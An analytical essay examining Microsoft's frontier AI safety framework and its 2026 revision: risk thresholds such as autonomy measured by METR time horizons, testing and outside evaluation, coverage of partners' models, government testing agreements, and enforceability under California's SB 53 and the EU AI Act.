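- Under the policy that SaferAI scored, Anthropic compared a model's abilities with a fixed baseline from 2023. It could reconsider the required safeguards if a rival went ahead without them, but it had to remain more cautious than the rival and argue for regulation.
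- Google says that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt them too.

Microsoft's clause has no fixed date, no duty to disclose the comparison and no minimum standard. It also applies earlier than OpenAI's. When OpenAI relaxes a safeguard, the public should hear about it. Microsoft includes the comparison in the rating itself, so a reader who sees "medium" can't tell whether the model is weak or whether similar models already exist. Microsoft could fix this by publishing two ratings, one before the comparison and one after.

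The 2026 revision keeps the clause but changes the sentence that introduces outside factors. Test results and factors outside the model "inform" the rating in version 1, but "may also inform" it in the revision. Microsoft probably meant to make the outside factors optional, which gives evaluators another choice that readers can't see.

### Rating a model from late 2026

The advanced autonomy scale is the easiest for outsiders to apply, because Microsoft describes its lower levels partly by how long the work would take a person. These times are also the closest Microsoft comes to numerical thresholds, a point Stelling and colleagues don't mention.

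| Risk level | What the model can do alone |
|---|---|
| Low | A small number of basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour |
| Medium | More complex tasks, including software tasks equal to a few hours of human work, but a person must step in when complex errors occur or conditions change |
| High | A range of general tasks equal to several days of human work, correcting complex errors itself; or the vast majority of coding tasks at the level of human experts |
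| Critical | The whole of AI research and development, at a fraction of the cost of human labour and much faster |

METR measures something similar, called a time horizon. It records or estimates how long people need for each task in a large collection, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives time horizons of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later.

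Five hours is close to Microsoft's medium level. Twelve hours is a day and a half of work, more than "a few hours" but hardly "multiple days", so Opus 4.6 falls between medium and high. The measurement is also too imprecise to show which level the model reached. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from less than one working day to more than eight. One reason is that only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR (2026) would take a person eight hours or more.

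METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can handle doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

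Suppose Microsoft had trained a model with the same abilities. A working week is several days, so the model meets the time requirement for high. Three doubts remain:

- **Reliability:** METR's measure is based on a 50% success rate, whereas Microsoft says only that the model "can" complete the tasks. A model that fails half the time might not count as correcting its own errors.
- **Range:** Microsoft asks for general tasks, and models are weaker outside work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which models designed new tests for AI systems. METR's staff judged none of them useful.
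- **The yardstick:** Human time is an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of two minutes and of thirty are almost equally hard for models. Above thirty minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length, and all of Microsoft's boundaries are in that region.

High is still the most defensible rating. The model needs to meet only one of the two descriptions, and the second concerns coding, where models are strongest. Medium describes a few hours of work with a person standing by, but this model can finish a week's work alone. Critical would go too far, because the model can't design a useful test and so has not automated all of AI research.

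Under the 2026 revision, Microsoft would then have to protect the weights against most cybercrime groups and insiders. It would review the model further, add safeguards and test it again, and the result would have to be low or medium. Refusals wouldn't help much, because the concern is the model's ability to do ordinary work for a long time without supervision. Microsoft would have three options:

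1. It could restrict the product, for example by limiting how long the model works or by requiring a person to approve each stage. That would fit the medium level, but it would remove much of what customers would pay for.
2. It could argue that the risk is only medium even though the ability is high, since GPT-6 Astra is already available and the new model adds little to it.
3. It could conclude that it can't sufficiently reduce the risk, and pause development and deployment.

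The text supports more than one of these. The passage on re-testing requires the model's "capabilities" to be rated low or medium, which points to restricting the product or pausing. The passage on release requires the model to be "mitigated to low or medium risk level", which allows the second option. Executives could release the model unrestricted without breaking a rule, as long as they accepted the comparison with GPT-6 Astra. The framework would have committed Microsoft to heavier security, a second test and a written case for release, but not to a particular decision.

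Microsoft wrote these levels in February 2025 and kept them a year later. The revision allows up to twelve months between discussions of the framework. At the pace Faisal reports, the length of task that leading models can complete grows about tenfold in that time. A leading general-purpose model now plausibly starts at the high level, so Microsoft will have to restrict such models, rely on comparisons with rivals, or rewrite the scale.

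## Who tests the models, and reliance on partners

A model gets a high rating only if testing reveals what it can do. Stelling and colleagues scored version 1 of the framework on five aspects of this testing. Microsoft scored well for its testing methods but poorly for outside checks.

| What a company should set out | Weight | Microsoft | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation that matches attackers' efforts | 30% | 75% | 90% (OpenAI) |
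| How often it repeats the tests | 25% | 75% | 100% (Anthropic) |
| How it allows for later improvements to a model | 15% | 50% | 50% (Microsoft, Anthropic) |
| Outside vetting of the test methods | 15% | 0% | 25% or less |
| Outside repetition of the tests | 15% | 10% | 50% (Anthropic) |

Microsoft scored 50% after weighting, and Anthropic scored 64%, the highest of the twelve companies. Microsoft earned only 1.5 of its 50 points from the last two rows, which carry 30% of the weight.

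### How hard and how often Microsoft tests

Microsoft scored 75% for elicitation because it ties its evaluators' efforts to the resources of likely attackers and names several techniques. Five companies scored 0%. Stelling and colleagues still want to know what resources Microsoft assumes an attacker has and how much compute its evaluators use for fine-tuning. Two evaluators could both claim to have followed the framework even if one, picturing a lone hacker with a few thousand dollars, stopped after a week of prompting, and the other, picturing a state-backed group, fine-tuned the model and built tools for it.

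The score also doesn't reflect a gap in the framework, which lists fine-tuning "or" better prompting and tools as ways to bring out a model's abilities, so evaluators don't have to do both. On the CBRN scale, a model that doesn't answer questions about CBRN weapons counts as low. Evaluators who only prompted a model that had learned to refuse could therefore rate it low even if it knew the answers, and someone who stole the model could later train it to stop refusing. SaferAI's criterion mentions testing a "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't taught to refuse. Microsoft doesn't mention such a version in either edition of the framework.

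Microsoft scored 75% on testing frequency for running both the first screen and the deeper assessment at least every six months. It lost marks because, unlike Anthropic, it doesn't also link repeat tests to growth in training compute. Naver scored 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven companies scored 10% or less.

The 50% score for later improvements is based on the same repeat tests. Microsoft doesn't say how it allows for gains that appear between tests, which can be large for reasoning models because users can let them compute for longer.

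The 2026 revision weakens this part of the framework by dropping the six-month deadline for the deeper assessment. Material changes now trigger a repeat, and Microsoft's examples are significant fine-tuning and letting people fine-tune the model.

Suppose that eight months after a release, a university group publishes a free program that lets the unaltered model carry out cyberattacks it used to fail at. Microsoft could treat this as a material change, but its examples of such changes don't make clear whether it must. The old deadline would have required a new test within months. The six-monthly screen might miss the problem because it relies on general benchmarks, on which an older model is unlikely to stand out. In its April 2025 disclosure to the OECD scheme, Microsoft warned that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real-world settings.

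### Outside testers

Version 1 of the framework says outside experts take part in evaluations "as appropriate", so Microsoft could comply without inviting any. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 0% for outside vetting, in which independent experts examine the test methods, and 10% for outside repetition, in which they run the tests themselves.

Vetting a test's method and repeating the test catch different mistakes. In its wider AI programme, Microsoft often tests a system with two other AI models. One simulates a hostile user, and the other judges the conversations using instructions from human experts. Microsoft compares the judge's decisions with those of people and adjusts the instructions. Suppose the judge reports harmful answers in 2% of conversations but misses half of the conversations that contain them. Repeating the test with the same judge would give 2% again, but an outsider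 who vetted the method could discover that the true figure was 4%.

Stelling and colleagues suspected that Microsoft's outside experts mostly join tests that Microsoft runs. The OECD disclosure supports this suspicion, so the 10% looks fair. In it, Microsoft says outsiders write prompts for test sets, help define risks and advise on translation. Microsoft also uses specialist evaluators for tailored tests, but presents this as help with its own evaluations.

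The 2026 revision is more definite, saying that Microsoft engages qualified third parties to evaluate its models in ways "appropriate to the risk profile of the model". They sometimes test a model through an API, which lets software send it prompts and receive its answers, and sometimes review tests that Microsoft has already run. These activities resemble the two practices on which Microsoft scored so badly.

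Two weaknesses remain. An outsider with only ordinary API access usually can't remove a model's refusals or inspect its weights, so an outside test may be shallower than Microsoft's own. The condition about the risk profile is also partly circular, because Microsoft learns a model's risk profile largely from its own tests. If its evaluators underrate a model's risks, Microsoft has less reason to bring in the outsiders who might notice. Microsoft could avoid this by requiring an outside test of every model that reaches the deeper assessment.

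On SaferAI's scale, the new wording might earn 25% for both vetting and repetition. Losing the six-month deadline might cut the score for frequency from 75% to 50%. These changes would almost exactly cancel out and leave Microsoft's testing score at 50%.

Microsoft also scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside findings, as did every other company. To score points, a company must let outside evaluators write their reports independently. In the revision, Microsoft promises to disclose, "where applicable", how, and how much, third parties took part, but not what they found. If an outside group discovered a serious flaw, Microsoft could meet this commitment by describing the group's role without mentioning the flaw.

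### What Microsoft publishes

Microsoft does better on its promise to publish its own results. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% for sharing them, but its zero for non-interference lowered its transparency score to 64%, the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic had the highest score, at 77%.

Microsoft also promises documentation that summarises the evaluations, the deeper assessment and the safeguards. It says this might include, for example, tasks that a model "robustly fails to complete" and that would be essential for a high or critical rating. This would be useful evidence because outside specialists could try to disprove a claim that a model couldn't complete a particular step in a cyberattack, which they can't do with a bare rating of "medium".

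However, the explanation for the 75% contains a misreading. Stelling and colleagues credit Microsoft with sharing substantial detail about its models, "seemingly" with members of the Frontier Model Forum, but this joins two separate passages. Microsoft offers the Forum contributions to research and best practice, while the detailed documentation is for people who build the model into their own systems. The credit is also hard to reconcile with the 10% Microsoft scores elsewhere in the study for sharing information with other companies and governments. Microsoft does make the promise to the public, though, so the 75% may not need to fall by much.

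Microsoft sets no deadline for publication, so it could release a model first and publish the evaluations months later. Stelling and colleagues also wanted Microsoft to commit to alerting the authorities when a model reaches the critical level. Anthropic made a similar promise in the policy they scored, saying it would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than the company's second-lowest safety standard. In the 2026 revision, Microsoft says it will report information about tracked capabilities "as required by regulation" and as appropriate to manage the risks, which adds little to what the law already requires.

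### Whether the framework covers partners' models

These promises apply only to models under the framework. Microsoft also sells models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and Digital Applied's *Microsoft's MAI Models at Build 2026* (2026) describes a catalogue of 11,000 open models alongside them. One could object that Microsoft profits from powerful models without promising to test them for dangerous abilities.

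Stelling and colleagues don't raise this objection when they explain Microsoft's testing scores. In announcing its tracker, the Midas Project criticises Microsoft only for its thresholds. The objection is therefore an inference from the framework's wording and should not be attributed to either group.

Version 1 doesn't make clear whether it covers other companies' models, but a reading limited to Microsoft's own models fits the text better. Microsoft applies the first screen to any model that it "expects may have frontier capabilities" and to any model above the compute threshold. It doesn't limit either rule to models it has trained, so read literally, the rules could include OpenAI's best models. But the rest of the procedure assumes that Microsoft is the developer. The first screen starts during pre-training, which is impossible for another company's finished model, and Microsoft can't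 pause a partner's development. Microsoft also describes the framework as a way to assess "Microsoft's most advanced AI models".

The 2026 revision makes this much clearer. In the appendix notes on loss of control and harmful manipulation, Microsoft writes that the framework "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft", meaning development of its own models. The main rule on scope still refers to "any model" subject to frontier AI laws, which could include a partner's. But Microsoft has a separate rule for other companies' models that it substantially fine-tunes, and it would hardly need that rule if the framework already covered them.

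The fine-tuning rule covers few partners' models. If a partner trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOPs and Microsoft knows that figure, Microsoft has to screen the model only after fine-tuning it with more than 10^26 FLOPs. If Microsoft doesn't know the figure, the limit falls to about 3.3 × 10^24, thirty times lower. It is sensible to set a stricter limit when Microsoft doesn't know how a model was made, but adapting a model to a product usually takes far less compute than either limit. The rule also doesn't mention fine-tuning by customers.

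Neither version of the framework has a clause that allows Microsoft to accept a maker's test results. The only explicit requirement to test partners' models is the 2026 rule for those that Microsoft substantially fine-tunes. For models covered by the framework, Microsoft writes that "we will conduct" the later assessments, which suggests that it will run its own tests. Other models receive "relevant evaluation" under Microsoft's wider AI programme, but the framework doesn't specify who carries it out or whether it includes tests for help with weapons.

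Microsoft's reworked Responsible AI Standard may fill the gap. According to *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (Lagonsin, 2026), the Standard has separate requirements for models, platform services and applications, and for Microsoft's role in building or deploying them. It could therefore require particular checks of a partner's model, but readers can't tell from the framework alone whether it does.

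The framework leaves out most partners' models, so Microsoft relies on the makers to test them unless it tests them itself under other rules. The framework does not tell Microsoft to rely on its partners' tests.

### Should a distributor rely on the maker?

The maker of a model is usually in the best position to test it. It has the weights, so it can fine-tune the model freely and remove its refusals. It can start testing during training, and its staff know how the model tends to behave. The makers' written plans are also at least as good as Microsoft's. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for elicitation, compared with Microsoft's 75%, and scored Anthropic's testing fourteen points higher than Microsoft's overall. If Microsoft repeated the makers' tests with less access, it might learn very little.

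Cost is a weaker argument. Microsoft couldn't examine thousands of models in depth, but it would only need to examine the few near the frontier. It also has its own experienced testers, and reports that its AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025.

The main argument against relying on the maker's tests is that the maker has a commercial interest in the result. A high risk rating can delay a release or force the company to restrict the product. The distributor has a similar interest, because it also earns money when customers use the model. Outside checks at the makers are discretionary, and Anthropic and OpenAI scored only 50% and 25% for having outsiders repeat their tests.

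Relying on a partner's tests also assumes that results are available. A distributor that depended on published tests would have had little to read about Grok 4, which xAI released without a model card.

Even a thorough test by the maker may not apply fully to the distributor's product. Results for the bare model should carry over, since the weights are the same, but results with safeguards may not. If a maker tests its model behind a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses, and a distributor offers the same model behind a different filter, the maker's test doesn't measure how well the distributor's filter works.

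A distributor can reasonably rely on a model's maker to measure the model's raw abilities, provided the maker tests seriously and shares the details. This reliance is much harder to defend for safeguards that the distributor controls. Microsoft could require detailed results before it sells a frontier model, run a shorter set of tests on its own version, and tell customers which company ran each test. This would cost far less than a second full assessment and would provide at least some independent check on the maker's results.

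### Testing agreements with governments

Microsoft has since agreed to let government specialists test its own models. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* announced that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI is the US government's main contact for testing commercial AI. Such agreements let it evaluate models before and after their public release and do research with the developers.

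CAISI's access can go well beyond an ordinary API. According to NIST, developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards, which would keep a model from looking harmless only because it refuses requests. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

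Microsoft announced its US agreement alongside one with the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft says that testing for national security threats needs expertise "uniquely held" by such institutes and the agencies they work with, so it must be done with governments. This is a stronger case for outside testers than any in the framework, which lets Microsoft decide whether and how to involve them.

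The two agreements cover different work. In the US, Microsoft will work with CAISI on adversarial testing, including shared datasets and reproducible procedures. The British partnership looks more like a research programme. The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* lists methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research into how conversational AI affects users in sensitive situations. Microsoft says that together the agreements include tests of its frontier models, but the British institute's announcement contains no promise of access before release.

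In June 2026 Microsoft also signed a memorandum with Singapore to explore ways of testing frontier models and to exchange good practice, as Lee (2026) reported in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*. The company has launched an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents, according to its 2026 transparency report.

These agreements improve on the framework's promises but aren't part of the framework, so ending them wouldn't break any of its commitments. Neither version of the framework mentions CAISI or the British institute. When Microsoft announced the agreements, it didn't promise to wait for test results before releasing a model, to publish the results, or to fix every problem the testers found. NIST expects the work to lead to "voluntary product improvements".

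Governments provide a second check on some of the partners' models. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with the US institute since 2024. This weakens the objection that nobody except the maker tests the models Microsoft sells. But Microsoft doesn't control these tests, and NIST didn't promise in its announcement to share the results with distributors.

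Access can also depend on politics. In September 2026 the White House wanted US officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). About two weeks later the administration dropped its request that the companies withhold unreleased models from the institute, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). While the request stood, a distributor that left testing to model makers and governments risked losing one of its few independent checks before release.

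## Whether the policy binds a distributor that is becoming a developer

When Microsoft published version 1 of the framework in February 2025, it depended on OpenAI for its most capable models. Promising to test or pause its own models constrained it little, because it had few that would have warranted a pause. Microsoft now trains large models itself. For the policy to be serious, it has to apply to the models Microsoft builds and be able to change decisions about them, and Microsoft has to face consequences for breaking it.

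### From selling models to building them

In October 2023, when Microsoft still shared a Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, it also supported a coordinated global licensing regime for frontier models, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*.

Microsoft's own large models come from its Microsoft AI division. It trained MAI-1, a 2025 model, on about 15,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, according to the technical note *MAI-1*. In June 2026 it launched seven models at once, including MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* stresses that the division trained all seven without distillation, the practice of teaching one model to imitate another's answers.

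At the same time, a revised agreement left Microsoft free to compete directly with its partner OpenAI, according to Sweezy's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (2026). By July, Microsoft was running some app features on its own models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, according to Stan's *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (2026). Microsoft announced another seven models in November in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (Microsoft AI, 2026).

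Microsoft's most ambitious model so far may be MAI-Base-2, which it announced in October 2026. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report based on one in Business Insider, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told a staff meeting the same day that the model outperforms the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and took a quarter of the computing power to train. A base model has finished pre-training but not the later training that turns it into a useful assistant. Microsoft still sells OpenAI's models and uses them in its own products, but assessors can no longer judge it only as a distributor.

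### A model that equals its rivals

Under version 1, only models that show "frontier capabilities" go on to the deeper capability assessment. In a footnote, Microsoft says a model qualifies if it makes a "significant jump" beyond the existing frontier in one of the six general abilities that the first screen measures, or if it goes beyond the frontier in most of them. A model that only matches the best existing models therefore does not qualify.

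Suppose Microsoft trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOPs, and it scores exactly as well as the best rival on all six abilities. Version 1 would treat it as follows:

1. The compute rule doesn't apply, because it covers only models pre-trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs.
2. The first screen is still required if the team was aiming for frontier capabilities, or if Microsoft expected the model to have them. A team that wanted only to catch up could argue that neither was true. Assume that this team had hoped to win, so the screen goes ahead.
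3. The model shows no jump in any ability and leads in none of the six. It has no frontier capabilities as Microsoft defines them, and the framework doesn't require the deeper assessment.

Without that assessment, the model gets no risk rating, so it never triggers the stronger security, the extra safeguards or the re-test. Microsoft is also unlikely to find a risk that would make it pause. The rival model's developer may have found that the model could help a science graduate build a known chemical weapon, which would be a high risk on Microsoft's scale. Microsoft's equally capable model might have the same ability, but Microsoft would not have to check.

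The definition also creates an odd cut-off. If the model led its rival by one point on three of the six abilities, it would probably not need the deeper assessment. A one-point lead on a fourth would give it a majority and make the assessment compulsory, although its dangerous abilities would hardly have changed.

This example is an inference from the footnote, not a finding by SaferAI or another assessor. It resembles Stelling and colleagues' objection to the marginal uplift clause, but the footnote goes further because it lets the comparison with rivals determine whether evaluators test for a danger at all, not only how they rate it.

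Microsoft would defend this as proportionate, since a model no better than one already on sale may add little risk. But the rival's safeguards don't protect Microsoft's model. Someone blocked by OpenAI's filters could turn to an equally capable Microsoft model, and Microsoft wouldn't know how dangerous that was without testing it. The defence has also weakened over time, because the best models of late 2026 can plausibly do enough unsupervised work to rate high for autonomy, and a model that only equals them would rate high too.

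### What the 2026 revision changes

In the 2026 revision, Microsoft deleted the definition of frontier capabilities, but any model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" still goes on to the deeper assessment. The deletion may be an improvement, because a model that equals its best rival would qualify in the ordinary sense of "frontier". However, Microsoft could keep applying the old definition internally, and its change log doesn't mention the deletion.

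The first screen now covers models that fall under frontier AI laws, and the laws Microsoft names rely heavily on training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOPs, though the European Commission can also designate smaller models. California's law applies above 10^26. The model in the example would exceed the European threshold, so Microsoft would have to screen it whatever its team intended. Whether it then received the deeper assessment would depend on the undefined term.

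A common rule of thumb estimates the pre-training compute of Microsoft's real models as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words that a model processes. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, and Microsoft's recent base models use only some of theirs. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report, gives 34.7 billion active parameters and 33.55 trillion tokens for MAI-Base-1, the base model of MAI-Thinking-1. MAI-Base-2 has 80 billion active parameters, according to 凤凰网. The table's estimate for MAI-Base-2 assumes that Microsoft trained it on as many tokens as MAI-Base-1.

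| Model | Estimated pre-training compute | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| MAI-Base-1 | About 7 × 10^24 | No | No |
| MAI-Base-2 | About 1.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

The estimates leave out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model improves by trial and error. That stage would have had to use a little over 40% as much compute as pre-training to lift MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first widely available reasoning model, above the European threshold. If it used less, and the Commission did not designate the model, MAI-Thinking-1 fell outside the main rule for the first screen.

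MAI-Thinking-1 is also the closest real case to the worked example. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) describes it as medium-sized and "toe-to-toe" with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. The model scored 97% on a mathematics competition from 2025, but Microsoft couldn't use that test in its screen, which admits only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. Matching a rival on one benchmark and doing well for its size would not have qualified the model as having frontier capabilities under version 1.

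Tying the screen to compute is a particular drawback for Microsoft because its engineers aim to get more performance from less compute. If a rival trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOPs and Microsoft matched its performance with a quarter as much compute, only the rival's model would exceed the European threshold. The old rule covering any model Microsoft expected to have frontier capabilities would have been a useful backstop for very efficient models, but the revision dropped it.

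The same gap can leave specialised models outside the required screening. gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026) lists MAI Cyber 2 Flash, which appears to be meant for security work. Finding a flaw to repair takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit, so such a model is an obvious candidate for the cyber tests. The revision requires it to enter the first screen only if a frontier AI law covers it or Microsoft made it by substantial fine-tuning. A small model, or one adapted with a tenth of its base model's compute instead of the required third, could meet neither condition.

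Customers can also change a model after release. When Microsoft AI launched its June models, it announced that developers would be able to tune a model's weights. Under the revision, opening a model to customers' fine-tuning can trigger a repeat of the deeper assessment if the model has already had one, but it doesn't trigger a first one.

### Two readings of a bold promise

Even a model within the framework's scope tests Microsoft's seriousness only if the rules could change the company's decision. Stelling and colleagues, who leave Microsoft out of their "frontier five", found good practice outside that group. They warn that bold promises may be easy for companies behind the frontier to make, but they also say the leaders could learn from this good practice. They don't choose between these readings and suggest research into how closely companies' practice follows their commitments.

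Microsoft alone scored highest on at least three of the sixteen criteria where an outsider had the top score: internal audit, describing its governance and naming an owner for its risks. The sceptical reading fits some of these better than others. Microsoft had an audit department before it had a frontier policy, so promising one took little effort, but the department is real. Giving executives the final decision on a release proves much less until they have refused or delayed a model that the company wanted to sell.

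The promise to pause best shows how Microsoft's position as a distributor affects its commitments. Microsoft could pause MAI-Base-2 and go on selling models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas OpenAI would be stopping its main business if it stopped developing models. Microsoft therefore gave up little by making the promise, which makes it weak evidence of seriousness. But the promise is also easier to keep, because a company with other suppliers has less need to release a model it has doubts about. Microsoft loses some of this advantage each time it moves a product to its own models, as it is doing with its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. According to gen-ai.news, Microsoft built MAI Code 2 for Copilot.

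The two readings also imply different behaviour as a company approaches the frontier. If its promises required little of it when it made them, it would be expected to weaken them once they begin to restrict it. Stelling and colleagues saw some weakening at two leading developers, xAI and Google DeepMind. For example, the third version of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify a release by comparing its added risk with that of competitors' models, which the second version did not. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may change its public wording without changing its practice.

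Microsoft's record is mixed. Its 2026 revision kept the promise to pause and the descriptions of the risk levels, and added two dangers. It dropped the six-month deadline for repeating the deeper assessment and the rule covering any model Microsoft expected to be at the frontier. But Microsoft published the revision four months before it launched MAI-Thinking-1 and eight months before it announced MAI-Base-2, so neither reading has had a fair test. Its next yearly discussion of improvements is due by February 2027. If Microsoft then loosens the promise to pause or raises the risk levels to fit its new models, the sceptics will have a much better case.

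### What Microsoft published about its own model

Published results could show whether the framework has already affected a decision. Microsoft promised to publish risk classifications, but Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* gives none and doesn't mention the framework. The card refers readers to the technical report for safety evaluations. That report covers internal safety tests and adversarial testing by Microsoft AI's own staff and by independent testers.

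Microsoft therefore did test the model for safety, and two of the concerns in its case study, cyber misuse and autonomous action, overlap with tracked capabilities. The missing rating has at least two possible explanations. The model may never have reached the deeper assessment, so there was no classification to publish. Or Microsoft may have rated it and left the result off the card. Customers can't tell which from the card, but Microsoft could make this clear by adding one line stating whether it ran the first screen and what the result was.

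Microsoft also promises documentation with "details of prohibited uses", but the card's entry for an acceptable use policy reads "The provider has not supplied this information", and the provider is Microsoft. Its general code of conduct for AI services, which the revision cites, still restricts what customers can do. But the omission suggests that whoever filled in the card wasn't working from the framework's list.

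In its launch post, Microsoft AI says that during training it treated both harmful answers and needless refusals as defects, weighted by how severe the potential harm was. That may be a good way to train a model, but it doesn't show that the framework could have stopped the release.

### What a breach would cost under California law

For most of 2025, breaking the framework would mainly have damaged Microsoft's reputation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, then introduced fines for breaking such policies. It became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. The act requires large frontier developers to have a framework that also covers models they use only internally. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still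 legally unclear.

The fine is small for Microsoft, whose revenue was about $282 billion in the year to June 2025, or more than $1 million every two minutes. A public case brought by California's attorney general would probably hurt Microsoft more than the fine, particularly because the company relies on its compliance to sell AI to banks and governments.

Microsoft may not be subject to the fine at all. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer is a company that meets two conditions:

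- **Revenue:** The company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Microsoft easily meets this condition.
- **Compute:** It has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The evidence on compute is inconclusive. MAI-Base-1 used far too little to pass the 10^26 threshold. MAI-Base-2 would have needed about 208 trillion tokens to pass it in pre-training, more than six times as many as its predecessor. Suleyman's comparison also suggests a total below the threshold, because a quarter of OpenAI's compute exceeds 10^26 only if OpenAI used more than 4 × 10^26. But reinforcement learning could add a good deal of compute, and any larger training run that Microsoft has started but not announced would also count.

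Microsoft aligned the framework's scope with laws such as SB 53, which shows that it is preparing to comply but doesn't prove that SB 53 already covers the company. Based on the compute estimates alone, MAI-Base-2 probably doesn't make Microsoft a large frontier developer.

If SB 53 does apply, some promises in the revision would be much easier to enforce than others.

| Promise | What could show a breach |
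|---|---|
| Repeat the first screen at least every six months | The dates of the tests |
| Publish material revisions within 30 days | The dates of adoption and publication |
| Publish a model's risk classification | A released model with a rating that Microsoft never published |
| Give models with frontier capabilities the deeper assessment | Little, because Microsoft no longer defines the term |
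| Pause if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk | Internal evidence that Microsoft thought its safeguards inadequate and continued |

The most important promises are therefore the hardest to enforce. Evidence for the last row would probably have to come from inside the company. SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. Microsoft's own reporting channels don't provide for this.

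### The European penalties

The EU could impose a far larger penalty. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, which for Microsoft would be more than $8 billion. These fines are for breaching the Act, not a company's own policy, but providers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria.

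Microsoft has signed the Code, so a regulator now reads its framework, but the Code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. MAI-Base-2 would pass the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs if Microsoft trained it on more than about 21 trillion tokens, which is fewer than it used for MAI-Base-1. The chapter will therefore probably cover MAI-Base-2 once Microsoft offers it in Europe. MAI-1 may also have passed the threshold, since its cluster could have done that much computation in about 19 days at a typical 400 trillion useful calculations a second per chip.

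For now, Europe has more leverage over Microsoft than California does. The AI Office can compare the framework with the Code's criteria and ask for nonpublic information. A vague threshold would be difficult to enforce in a Californian court, but a regulator who wants measurable risk levels could still find it inadequate.

### Whether legal force makes the policy better

Stelling and colleagues describe two purposes a framework can serve. It can help a company learn how to manage new risks, which favours flexible wording, or it can let outsiders hold the company to account, which requires specific promises. They find that current frameworks suit the first purpose better. The Midas Project was asking for accountability when it complained about vague thresholds. Microsoft's case for verbal thresholds and the Frontier Model Forum's warning about fixed ones are both arguments for flexibility.

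Each side has a point about Microsoft's document, but laws such as SB 53 give it the second purpose whether or not Microsoft wrote it for that. Some competitors responded by writing separate documents. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 alongside its main safety policy. TensorFeed describes OpenAI's document, also called the Frontier Governance Framework, as the legally enforceable part of the company's safety commitments. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework still goes beyond what the law requires.

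Microsoft has kept all its commitments in one document. If SB 53 applies to Microsoft, and Microsoft relies on the framework to comply, the promise to pause could become a legal duty. This possibility is the best reason to take the policy more seriously than its scores would justify, because a company with two documents can keep its strongest promises in the one that nobody can enforce.

The same arrangement gives Microsoft a reason to keep its wording loose, since more precise definitions make violations easier to prove. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but they regard this as part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide. Microsoft's lawyers may see it differently, and fining a company for breaking its published promises doesn't make it publish better ones. The European criteria can do that, because they specify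 what the framework has to contain.
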